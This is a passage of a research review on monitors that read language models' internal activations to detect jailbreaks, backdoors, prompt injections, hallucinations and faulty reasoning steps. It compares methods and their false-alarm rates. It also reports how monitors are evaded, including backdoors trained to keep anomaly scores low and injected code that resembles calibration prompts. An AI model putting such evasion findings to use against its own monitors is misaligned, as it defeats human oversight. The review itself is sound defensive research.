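Another limitation is that the Llama and Gemma versions in the study are base models, which have not had the later training that teaches a model to refuse. The harmful prompts are mostly direct requests, and the study did not check whether any of them produced a harmful answer. The results are therefore better evidence of how models process harmful requests than of how jailbreaks defeat safety training. The study also did not test adaptive attackers, who would revise their prompts until the score fell.

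The logit lens also adds computation. Llama-3.1-8B's output matrix holds about half a billion of the model's eight billion parameters, and a model normally applies it only once when reading a prompt, at the last position. Applying it at every position adds roughly 7% to the computation needed to process the prompt for one middle layer, and more than 50% for all eight. A monitor that used only the best layer would be practical.

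Nikolenko and colleagues set no alarm threshold, so their study gives no false positive rate. Results for similar detectors suggest that a threshold would be hard to set. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four other jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal state. They set the thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using a curated set of instructions. One of the detectors then flagged between 12 and 27% of prompts from real users, depending on the model. Setting the thresholds on real traffic controlled false alarms better, but some families of jailbreak then went largely undetected, including some for which the AUROC was high.

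Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make more modest use of entropy in *TERM*, a later defence. They measure how widely a model spreads its attention over earlier tokens, which differs from its uncertainty about the next token. They argue that the absolute level is unreliable, because harmless prompts can produce broad attention and malicious ones narrow attention. Their system compares each reply with the level at the end of its own prompt, and uses the difference to decide how strongly to damp one layer's updates. Dang and colleagues explicitly don't treat the signal as a label of harmfulness.

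### Measuring what each layer changes

In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) describe a monitor that learns what normal processing looks like from 200 harmless prompts and flags departures from it. The monitor uses neither entropy nor examples of attacks. They apply it to jailbreaks, backdoors and prompt injections. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted during training and set off by a particular trigger in the input. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model has to process, such as an email.

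The monitor reads the activation at the last token of the prompt and computes what each layer changed:

$$\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell.$$

In the residual stream, this difference is what that layer's attention heads and MLP added. The monitor then compares each entry of $\delta_\ell$ with its average $\mu_\ell$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$ on the harmless prompts:

$$s_\ell = \left\lVert \frac{\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\rVert_2.$$

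Unlike an ordinary norm, this score divides each entry's deviation by its normal variation, $\sigma_\ell$. Suppose one entry normally varies by 0.01 and is off by 0.05, while another normally varies by 1 and is off by 0.5. The second deviation is ten times larger and would dominate a norm. After the division, the first counts as 5 and the second as 0.5, so the smaller but more unusual deviation dominates.

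The monitor puts the layer scores on a common scale, as a vector $z$, and combines them into one number:

$$D = \sqrt{(z-\bar z)^\top P\,(z-\bar z)}.$$

The matrix $P$ accounts for layers whose scores normally rise and fall together, so a joint rise counts for less than a rise in one of them alone. If $D$ exceeds a threshold, the system returns a safe fallback message before the model has written anything. Min and colleagues set the threshold so that about 10% of harmless prompts should exceed it.

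The tests covered four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table's backdoor row shows averages for each model, and the other rows show results from individual tests.

| Threat | Attacks flagged | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Backdoors | 95.8–99.3% | 12.5–15.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 62–100% | 13–22% |
| Injected text instructions | 100% | 13–19% |
| Injected code | 43–100% | 13–19% |

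The backdoor figures leave out two of the 56 backdoored models because those two misbehaved even on clean inputs. The monitor missed about 77% of triggered inputs in each. Min and colleagues also compared 16 possible signals on Llama-3, including attention entropy, norms and a logit-lens measure. The change between layers separated the classes best on average.

The running cost is tiny. On the two models where they measured it, throughput stayed within 0.1% of the unmonitored rate.

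False alarms are the larger problem. Jain and colleagues had already judged dropping one harmless query in ten untenable, and this monitor usually drops more. At a 13% false positive rate, it would wrongly refuse about 130,000 requests in 1,000,000 mostly harmless exchanges. An operator could set a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms. Min and colleagues plot how many backdoor attacks the monitor would then catch, but they don't plot this for jailbreaks or injections.

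The paper attributes the overshoot beyond 10% to chance variation in a sample of 200. That explanation seems incomplete, since the average rate was too high for every model. The threshold calculation left each calibration prompt out of the step that estimates $P$, but apparently not out of the averages and standard deviations, which may have made the calibration prompts look a little too normal. The calibration prompts also have to match the intended use, since general instructions did not work as a baseline for email or questions about code.

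Unlike the entropy study, this one checked for a length effect, at least for injections. The length of the injected text correlated negatively with the rise in score for all four models in both settings. Min and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains a backdoor to keep $D$ low. Mild pressure had no effect on detection. Under the strongest pressure, between 4 and 76.5% of triggered inputs evaded the monitor, depending on the backdoor. For a version of the monitor that read only one layer, 90 to 100% did. They did not test jailbreaks or injections that adapt to the monitor.

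### What an operator learns from an alarm

The entropy study by Nikolenko and colleagues includes harmless prompts whose wording overlaps with harmful requests, such as "Explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste." On Llama, this prompt had a Kendall's tau of −0.667, meaning entropy fell in about five times as many pairs of positions as it rose. An operator who received an alarm for this prompt would know that entropy had fallen along it, but not whether the user worked in a hospital or wanted to dump waste illegally. A probe trained on labelled misuse can also get such a case wrong, but its alarm at least refers to a named kind of misuse.

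An alarm from the layer-change monitor means that the model processed the input differently from 200 harmless ones, not necessarily that the input is harmful. The injected text instructions it caught every time were harmless, such as a request to write the answer in a simple cipher. Inserting such an instruction into one question about code raised the score on Llama-3 from 4.2 to 16.5, far above the threshold of 5.6. Inserting malicious code into the same question lowered the score to 3.7.

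Min and colleagues attribute such misses to a lack of contrast, because code doesn't stand out among other code. Developers can therefore expect an attack to be most likely to get through when it resembles the calibration prompts. Results on harmful requests without jailbreak wording fit this explanation in the smaller models. The monitor flagged only 27% of these requests on Llama-3 and about 60 to 65% on two others, but it flagged 92% on the largest model.

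The individual layer scores might help an operator find the cause. Jailbreaks tended to produce the largest deviations in early layers, direct harmful requests in middle layers, and backdoors in late layers. However, text injected into questions about code also produced its largest deviations in late layers in three of the four models. A late peak could therefore mean that someone has tampered with the model or with a document. The operator should withdraw a tampered model but only needs to discard a tampered document.

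A second, slower detector could check the prompts that the entropy monitor flags. Min and colleagues tested an existing one, LLMScan, which disables layers and replaces tokens one at a time and measures how the model's behaviour changes. With labelled examples, it recognised even direct harmful requests almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all four models, so the relevant information was present in the models' internal processing. Its fastest recorded time on older V100 processors was 11 seconds per prompt, so one processor would need about 17 days to check 130,000 false alarms. LLMScan also needs separate training data for each model and each kind of attack, which the entropy monitor does not.

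## Uncertainty scores and the familiar-name circuit as detectors of invented facts

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they invent facts, such as a court case that never happened or a paper attributed to the wrong author, and state them as fluently as true ones. The reason to look for uncertainty is clearer for hallucinations than for jailbreaks. A model with no stored answer has to guess, and repeated guesses may differ.

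### Semantic entropy

Token entropy is a poor measure of this kind of guessing, because it also reflects hesitation about wording. A model might be equally likely to begin its answer with "Paris" or "It's Paris", which raises token entropy even though the two answers are the same. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, measures uncertainty about meaning instead. The monitor has the model answer the same question several times, then groups the answers that mean the same thing. Usually a second model does the grouping, by checking whether each answer implies the other. The score is the entropy over the groups:

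$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c,$$

where, in the simplest version, $p_c$ is the share of answers that fall in group $c$.

Suppose a model is asked ten times where a footballer was born, and it answers Leeds six times, York three times and Hull once. The semantic entropy is $-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1)$, or about 0.90 nats. It would be 0 if all ten answers were Leeds, and about 2.30, the maximum, if all ten were different.

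A score of 0 shows only that the model's answers are consistent. If the model learned the wrong birthplace from its training data, all ten answers may repeat the mistake, and the score will again be 0. An operator therefore can't treat a low score as confirmation that an answer is true.

The method also takes a lot of compute. Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much as generating one, and the second model may have to compare up to 45 pairs of answers. Long replies are even harder to compare because each can contain dozens of claims that can vary separately.

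In 2024 Kossen and colleagues tried to avoid the sampling by training probes to predict semantic entropy from a model's activations in one pass. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) report in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that these probes are competitive but less accurate than the sampling method. Like that method, the probes should also miss falsehoods that the model repeats consistently, because they are trained on semantic entropy scores, which are low for such falsehoods.

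### Entropy in three places at every layer

*TriLens*, a more recent one-pass detector, uses the logit lens. At each layer it applies the lens separately to the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP and the residual stream, and keeps only the entropy of each resulting distribution. A model with $L$ layers therefore gives $3L$ numbers, from 84 for Qwen2.5-7B to 126 for Gemma-2-9B. A small neural network trained on labelled answers turns these numbers into one score, so the detector is a probe whose inputs are aggregate statistics.

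The tests used three models and four sets of questions, usually with 10,000 examples from each set, half of them correct. HaluEval and SQuAD2 already include labels for right and wrong cases. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge, here without a supporting document. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3-8B.

| Detector | HaluEval | SQuAD2 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
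|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Output entropy, adjusted for length | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Probe on full activations (SAPLMA) | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| *TriLens* | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Across the three models, *TriLens* scored between 0.81 and 0.94 and came first in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, where the probe on full activations did slightly better. Most of the gain comes from following entropy through the layers. The residual stream alone averaged about 0.87, and adding the other two readings raised the average to 0.91. No single layer would do as well, and the best layer varied widely. In Gemma, it was layer 1 for HaluEval and layer 40 for TriviaQA.

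The detector also transferred fairly well. When the researchers trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another, AUROC averaged 0.848, compared with 0.907 when the training and test questions came from the same set. The probe on full activations fell from 0.778 to 0.678. But all four sets consist of short questions and answers, so this is a modest test of transfer.

A more serious problem is how the experiment produced wrong answers. The models read each answer in a single pass, and at least some of the answers came from the dataset rather than from the models. The explanation in *TriLens* assumes that the model recalls the right word while reading the wrong one in the supplied text, a conflict that could raise entropy in the middle layers. A model that invents a fact unprompted may have no right word to recall, and so no conflict to detect. Surprise at the wrong text can't fully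 explain the results, because plain perplexity did little better than chance on HaluEval and SQuAD2. Answer length could also contribute, and the comparison has no baseline that uses length alone.

Scores are lower on answers that models wrote themselves. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on similar logit-lens readings, including entropy and the rank of the chosen token at each layer, to predict whether an answer was correct. Accuracy was about 75%, and AUROC was a little over 0.70. For Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA, accuracy was 77.4%, but always guessing "correct" would have scored 73.5%. The benefit was larger for LLaMA 2 13B, at 77.9% against a baseline of 59.1%. With Llama 3 8B, asking the model how confident it was in its answer worked slightly better than the logit lens, at 78.9% against 78.2%. The classifiers and features differ from those in *TriLens*,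 so the gap between the two studies doesn't prove that ready-made answers inflated the higher scores. The obvious next step is to test *TriLens* on self-written answers.

The total computation depends on how often the monitor runs. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so scoring one token takes 96 multiplications by an output matrix of about half a billion parameters. That is roughly six times the computation the model needs to produce the token. An operator could easily run the monitor at one position per answer, but not throughout a long reply.

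### Attention sinks

Attention heads often send much of their attention to tokens with little meaning, such as the marker at the start of the text, a space or a full stop. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. In a text of $T$ tokens numbered from 0, the sink score of token $i$ for one head is the average attention it receives from itself and every later token:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{T-i}\sum_{u=i}^{T-1} A_{u,i},$$

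where $A_{u,i}$ is the share of token $u$'s attention that goes to token $i$. If a comma is followed by three tokens, and the four of them give it 10%, 50%, 40% and 60% of their attention, its score is 0.4.

Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, built a detector called SinkProbe from these scores. For each head, it keeps the few highest scores and ignores which tokens they belong to. A linear classifier then learns from labelled answers how to weight them. Because there are many heads, the classifier received 6,720 numbers in one analysis of Llama 3.2 3B. When the researchers penalised it for using too many, it performed about as well with 38 to 228 of them, depending on the dataset.

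The tests covered four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets, five of factual questions and two of mathematical problems. Here the models wrote the answers themselves. A program checked the answers for one of the mathematics sets, and GPT-4.1 judged the rest. SinkProbe's AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.896, and it came first in 23 of the 28 pairs of model and dataset. In 22 of those 23 pairs, it beat the runner-up by 2.2% or less, often within the variation between test runs.

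All the competitors were also attention-based detectors, and Binkowski and colleagues show that several of them partly measure sinks. The 23 wins are therefore good evidence that sink scores are a convenient summary of attention, but they don't show whether SinkProbe beats token entropy, semantic entropy or a probe on activations. The researchers also fitted a new classifier for each dataset and did not test whether any of them worked on another.

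SinkProbe's results on TruthfulQA are surprising. TruthfulQA contains questions to which people often give the same false answer, so a model may repeat that answer with confidence. In Carmichael's study, a probe for errors that output confidence misses performed close to chance on such falsehoods, but SinkProbe scored between 0.761 and 0.821 on TruthfulQA. Unlike Carmichael's probe, SinkProbe was trained on labelled answers to questions of the same kind. It may have found a sign of falsehood that confidence misses, or it may have learned which kinds of question these models get wrong. A transfer test would help show which.

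Transfer between models also looks doubtful. Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues found in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) that a probe on related attention statistics beat a method that samples several answers, on TruthfulQA and on a set of real search questions. But the attention pattern associated with false answers differed between models. In Llama and Mistral models, attention was spread more widely over earlier tokens, while in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, tokens attended more to themselves. The probe did worst on Qwen3-32B, the one large reasoning model in the study, possibly because its written reasoning changes how attention behaves.

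Binkowski and colleagues describe sink scores as correlational because they did not change any sinks to see whether the answers improved. An operator would also need specialised code to collect the scores while the model runs, because software that serves models efficiently avoids storing the full table of attention weights.

### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) started with the mechanism instead. They used attribution graphs, which trace how a model processes a single prompt, to study why Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024, answers some questions and declines others. A feature in such a graph is one component of a readable substitute for part of the model, and it tends to become active for one recognisable kind of content.

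In one test, a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name is unfamiliar to the model, which responds with an apology that it has no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features drives this response. Declining appears to be the default, because features active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant switch this group on. Features for unfamiliar names further strengthen its activation.

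When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball". Features for Jordan activate more general features for known names and known answers, and these suppress the "can't answer" group. In the proposed circuit, the model declines unless something familiar suppresses this group, so it needs no special signal that it lacks knowledge.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing the features directly:

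- When they strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.
- When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".
- When they strengthened the "unfamiliar name" features in the Jordan prompt, the model still did not decline, contrary to what the circuit predicts.

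Lindsey and colleagues also had to push the features far beyond their normal strength to get interesting effects. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

The circuit may explain how the model invents some facts. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several known-name and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they partly suppressed the "can't answer" group even though the model apparently had no paper of his to recall. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. For a less famous researcher, Josh Batson, the known-answer features were inactive and the model declined without intervention.

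The researchers selected these examples from their successes. They report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they say this is hard to quantify. Even a successful graph captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A familiar-name monitor would not need a new graph for every question, because it could use features that researchers had already found. But an operator who wanted a new graph to explain each alarm would often not get a useful one.

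### The same signal in Gemma and Llama

Similar features exist in models from other developers. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for them in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few active features. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones, or the reverse.

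Some features separated the two groups across all four subjects, and those that separated them best were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The second feature also responded more often to the titles of songs released after the model's training data ended.

The researchers then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost all of them, and strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers changed the model's weights so that no component could write in the unknown-name direction. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B, and again the researchers had to add a vector about twice as long as the residual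 stream.

They could also see part of how the feature works. Some later attention heads normally attend to a name and copy facts about it to the end of the question. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name, even for familiar names. This is a stronger basis for interpreting the signal than a correlation with errors, because it connects the feature to fact retrieval and to whether the model declines to answer, at least in small models and simple questions.

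### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

The Karpathy example is a single case. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) is a larger test of the difference between recognising a name and knowing facts. It used four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters and the names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones.

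Brzezinka used two statistics calculated from the MLP activations rather than the circuit. Both measured how concentrated the activity was in a few units before the model began its answer. The better of the two separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC between 0.95 and 1.00 for every model and subject. A trained probe scored 0.99 to 1.00. The statistics separated famous names from real but obscure ones just as well, so the result did not depend on invented names looking odd.

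An aggregate statistic, which requires no training, may therefore be enough for an operator who only wants to know whether a model recognises a name. The circuit work adds an explanation of what recognition does inside the model.

Neither the statistics nor the probe reliably indicated whether an answer was right. Brzezinka had each model describe each famous athlete five times, and another model judged the answers. The strict standard required all five answers to be entirely correct. The smallest model met it for none of the 42 athletes, and the largest for 19. Under a more lenient standard, the figures were 6 and 33. Some answers failed the strict standard because the length limit cut them off, but many failed because they included invented achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Yet even the smallest model already distinguished famous names from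 invented ones almost perfectly.

Among the famous athletes, the concentration statistics separated correct from false answers no better than the entropy of the first token. The probe reached 0.93 on the largest model, but its results were erratic. Brzezinka shuffled the labels and picked the best layer to see what score chance could produce, and one of the probe's scores was below that level.

Semantic entropy, computed from five samples, was much worse than the one-pass statistics at separating famous from invented names, scoring 0.71 to 0.83. It was better than the concentration statistics at telling whether answers about famous athletes were correct, scoring 0.87.

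Training also affects how useful a familiarity monitor would be. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of whom were obscure or invented, the Polish models declined twice and hedged once. They detected that a name was unfamiliar but answered anyway, so a familiarity monitor could prevent many invented facts. Claude 3.5 Haiku already seems to use the same kind of signal to decline. The invented facts that still reach its users are more likely to come from answers in which the familiar-name features were active, and a monitor that reads these features would miss them.

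### Detection in ordinary text

The familiar-name features have had little testing as detectors beyond prepared questions. Ferrando and colleagues tested a related feature as an error detector. They searched a small Gemma chat model for features whose activations differed between right and wrong answers, excluding questions the model declined to answer. The best feature, measured just before the answer began, reached an AUROC of 0.732 on questions about films, cities and songs.

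This feature also activates on ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. A monitor that checked the feature at every token would probably flag such statements even when they are accurate, so the moderate score at one fixed position is weak evidence of how well the monitor would work on a long reply.

Role-play is another likely source of false alarms. In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku to act as a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that it didn't know, although it answered correctly without the role. The role had strengthened its "I don't know" features, so an alarm based on those features would have wrongly indicated that the model lacked the knowledge.

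The features can also fail in the other direction. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. Steering the recognition features still worked on this false fact. Recognition apparently depends on whether the model has something stored under a name, true or not.

For long replies, the best evidence comes from trained probes. Three of the four researchers who found the entity features in Gemma later worked on *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, for which they trained new probes. Another model with web search labelled the names, dates and citations in long replies as supported or unsupported, and the probes learned from these labels to score each token during generation. On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic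 entropy adapted to long text. Training small additions to the model together with the probe raised the AUROC to 0.90.

The labels contain many errors. A human checker agreed with them in 42 of 50 cases. When Obeso and colleagues planted known errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling model found 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. Even with better labels, frequent false alarms would be a risk in long text. A probe that flags only 5% of correct names and dates will flag two, on average, in a reply that contains 40.

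In their transfer tests, probes trained on long replies worked well on short questions, but probes trained on short questions did not match them on long replies. High scores on TriviaQA may therefore be weak evidence of how well a detector such as *TriLens* or SinkProbe would perform on a page of medical advice.

Some detectors try to keep the readable features and use labels to choose among them. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps the small set of features whose peak activity is most informative about whether an answer departs from its source documents. *HalluSAE* (2026) links individual features to particular mistakes, such as a changed number or a swapped name. A reviewer could use such an alarm to decide what to check. But a feature that accompanies a mistake may not cause it, so these detectors are closer to probes with readable inputs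 than to tested circuits.

### What the alarms tell an operator

When semantic entropy raises an alarm, a reviewer can read the competing answers in the samples. In the footballer example, the reviewer would see Leeds, York and Hull and could look up the birthplace. A *TriLens* alarm gives a score based on entropy in about 100 places. The reviewer could see which layers had unusual entropy, but not which fact was doubtful. SinkProbe's score is no easier to interpret. The long-text probe marks suspicious words but gives no reason for marking them.

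An alarm from the familiar-name circuit would mean that the model answered even though it did not recognise a name, which suggests searching for the name or having the model decline to answer. This is also the only one of these alarms that comes with an explanation of why the model might be inventing something, and interventions have partly confirmed that explanation.

The table shows what the two approaches should do with four kinds of invention, if each works as intended.

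| Name | The model's false answers | Semantic entropy | Familiar-name features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | Vary between samples | Alarm | Alarm |
| Unfamiliar | Stay the same | No alarm | Alarm |
| Familiar | Vary between samples | Alarm | No alarm |
| Familiar | Stay the same | No alarm | No alarm |

Brzezinka's results support using both detectors, since each did better where the other was weak. An operator could run the familiarity check, which takes little compute, on every question and draw extra samples only when the name is familiar. This would reduce compute only slightly in a service where most questions concern familiar people and places.

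Neither signal detects the error in the last row, where a model has learned a falsehood about something it recognises. The Karpathy answer may belong there, if the model would name the same famous paper every time. A probe trained on checked facts might still detect some trace of the error, and SinkProbe's results on TruthfulQA do not rule this out. If the probe can't, the monitor has to compare the answer with a source outside the model.

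## Attribution graphs as a check on reasoning steps

Checking a line of arithmetic, unlike checking many facts, doesn't require a source outside the model. Many models write out their reasoning step by step, so researchers can label each step right or wrong and test which signal identifies the wrong ones. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) used such steps to compare the two bases directly. They tested output statistics and ordinary probes against their own method, circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV), which builds an attribution graph for every step.

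### From a reasoning step to a score

Zhao and colleagues began by training a transcoder for each of the 32 MLPs in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A transcoder takes the same input $x$ as the MLP and learns to produce the same output, but through a long list of features $f$ that are nearly all zero:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

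Here $x$ has 4,096 entries and $f$ has 131,072. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the 128 largest values. A transcoder, unlike the sparse autoencoders used on Gemma, imitates a computation, so researchers can trace influence through it from one layer to the next.

The second stage builds an attribution graph at the last token of each reasoning step. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the likeliest next tokens, plus "error" nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. The software holds the attention patterns and the normalisation at the values they had in that run. Everything between two features is then linear, and the influence of a source $s$ on a target $t$ is a product:

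$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the path between them. A feature with an activation of 3 and a path strength of 0.5 contributes 1.5 to its target. Holding these values fixed has a price. The graph can't show why an attention head attended to a particular token, and it misses most of the effect of entropy neurons.

Zhao and colleagues then cut the graph down to the parts that carry most of the influence on the output, typically 80%, and reduce it to a list of numbers. One of these is density, the number of edges divided by the number possible. A graph with five nodes and six directed edges has a density of 6/20, or 0.3. Finally, they train a classifier made of many small decision trees on labelled steps to turn the list into a single score.

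The labels came from arithmetic expressions, Boolean expressions built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not", and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. For the arithmetic and Boolean expressions, a larger Llama model judged each step and a program checked it, and Zhao and colleagues kept only the steps on which both agreed. For GSM8K they used only the larger model's judgements. They discarded everything after the first error in a solution, because a correct calculation on a wrong number is hard to label.

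### Better rankings, too many alarms

CRV had the highest AUROC on all three tasks.

| | Arithmetic | Boolean logic | School mathematics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CRV | 0.925 | 0.759 | 0.702 |
| Best baseline | 0.765 | 0.588 | 0.626 |
| Entropy | 0.600 | 0.536 | 0.567 |
| Linear probe | 0.542 | 0.529 | 0.559 |
| Share of steps that are wrong | 1.2% | 0.2% | 6.6% |
| CRV's false positive rate when it catches 95% of errors | 37% | 79% | 80% |

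The best baseline on all three tasks was an aggregate statistic. It was top-token probability on Boolean logic and energy, $-\log\sum_i e^{z_i}$, on the other two. Energy summarises the model's scores $z_i$ before softmax turns them into probabilities.

The last two rows matter more to an operator. In 100,000 Boolean steps, about 200 would be wrong, and a threshold that caught 190 of them would also flag about 79,000 correct steps. In arithmetic, the strongest case for CRV, the same catch rate would give 1,140 true alarms and about 36,600 false ones, or one true alarm in 33. In school mathematics, one alarm in 13 would be true, which is hardly better than picking steps at random and finding an error in one of every 15.

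The 79% false positive rate is shaky because Zhao and colleagues tested on only a fifth of the Boolean data. That fifth would contain about 50 wrong steps, so the false positive rate at a 95% catch rate depends on how the classifier scored the two or three errors that were hardest to catch. When they replaced the decision trees with a weighted sum, the rate fell to 69%, and training the transcoders further on chat data brought it to 67%. A random forest, which is also tree-based, had a rate of 100%.

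An operator willing to miss more errors would get fewer false alarms, at least in arithmetic, where the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.289 for CRV and 0.056 for the best baseline. Even so, an operator would probably use CRV to choose which steps to check again, since blocking every flagged step would stop many correct ones.

### Transfer between tasks

CRV mostly failed to carry over to unfamiliar tasks, where a circuit-based monitor is supposed to keep working. When Zhao and colleagues trained the classifier on arithmetic and tested it on school mathematics, which is largely arithmetic in words, AUROC fell to 0.570. Energy, which requires no training, scored 0.626. A classifier trained on Boolean logic scored 0.444 on school mathematics, which is worse than chance. CRV beat the best baseline only in the transfer from arithmetic to Boolean logic, by 0.616 to 0.588.

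Training on all three tasks together recovered most of the loss. The combined classifier scored 0.905 on arithmetic and 0.706 on school mathematics, close to the specialised versions, but only 0.652 on Boolean logic. This result is useful to a developer who knows in advance what the model will be doing. It isn't evidence of transfer, because the combined classifier was trained on labelled errors from every task in the test. Features that predict error on changed inputs have to be selected differently, by intervention.

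Zhao and colleagues conclude that each kind of reasoning fails in its own way inside the model. They may be right, but a classifier would also fail to transfer between datasets if it had learned superficial differences between right and wrong steps in each one.

### Summaries of a graph

CRV builds a detailed graph of features and their connections, but its classifier receives only counts, averages, maximums and measures of the graph's shape. These aggregate statistics don't identify which features are in the graph. For example, a graph for addition and a graph for multiplication can both have a density of 0.3. Zhao and colleagues call the inputs "primarily aggregative" and note that the classifier doesn't check whether an addition feature is active when the model is adding. They also didn't first identify a circuit for arithmetic and test it for faithfulness.

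Some of these statistics are familiar ones. The list includes top-token probability and entropy, which an operator could have without any graph. Zhao and colleagues removed one family of inputs at a time on the arithmetic task:

| Family removed | Examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---:|
| None | | 0.925 |
| Global | Number of active features, top-token probability, entropy | 0.896 |
| Node | Strength of activations, influence on the output, features per layer | 0.883 |
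| Topological | Density, hubs, path lengths | 0.909 |

Removing the global family of features lowered the score by 0.029, so output confidence can't account for most of CRV's lead. But removing the features that describe the graph's shape lowered it even less. The families overlap, and the study doesn't include results for each one alone. A classifier that used only the activations of transcoder features, with no graph, might come close to the full method with much less computation.

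CRV may also be using text length as a shortcut. In school mathematics, the total number of active features was one of the inputs that best separated right from wrong steps. Each of the 32 transcoders allows 128 active features per token, so if the total covers every token so far, it's roughly 4,096 times the number of tokens and measures little more than length. The model also makes more errors on longer problems. It solved 95% of arithmetic expressions with three operators but only 53% of those with ten. CRV kept its lead when Zhao and colleagues tested expressions with five, seven and ten operators separately, which addresses part of this concern, but they didn't compare it with a classifier that used only the length of the text and the position of the step.

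Much of the graph's signal exists before the faulty step is written, which casts doubt on the idea that the graph records how the step went wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested this by also drawing the graph at the end of the previous step. On arithmetic, AUROC fell from 0.925 to 0.860, still well above the best baseline. On school mathematics, it didn't fall (0.703 against 0.702). The early signal may reflect a bad plan or simply a hard problem. This helps a monitor, because a warning is more useful before the error than after it.

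### Repairing an error

The best evidence for a mechanism comes from two cases in which an intervention corrected the model's error. In the first, the model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding the other 7. CRV flagged the step, and the classifier's most influential inputs indicated an unusually strong activation late in the network. Zhao and colleagues traced this activation to one feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and let the model continue, it added 14 and 7, multiplied the result by 7 and reached the correct answer, 147.

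In the second example, the model evaluated −(5 + 4 × 9) as −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature led it to multiply 41 by −1, giving the correct answer, −41.

These repairs show that a person can start from an alarm, find a readable feature and change the outcome, which an entropy reading alone doesn't allow. But a feature in the last layer has no later layers to act on, so its only direct effect is on the next token. Silencing it probably made the model less likely to write "Multiply", and a model that has just written "Add" will go on to add. Blocking the word "Multiply" might have worked equally well. The feature may therefore have only expressed a wrong choice that was caused earlier in the computation. Zhao and colleagues present the repairs as a proof of concept. They don't report how many errors they tried to repair, or what happened when they silenced other features that were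 equally active.

### Why the probes scored near chance

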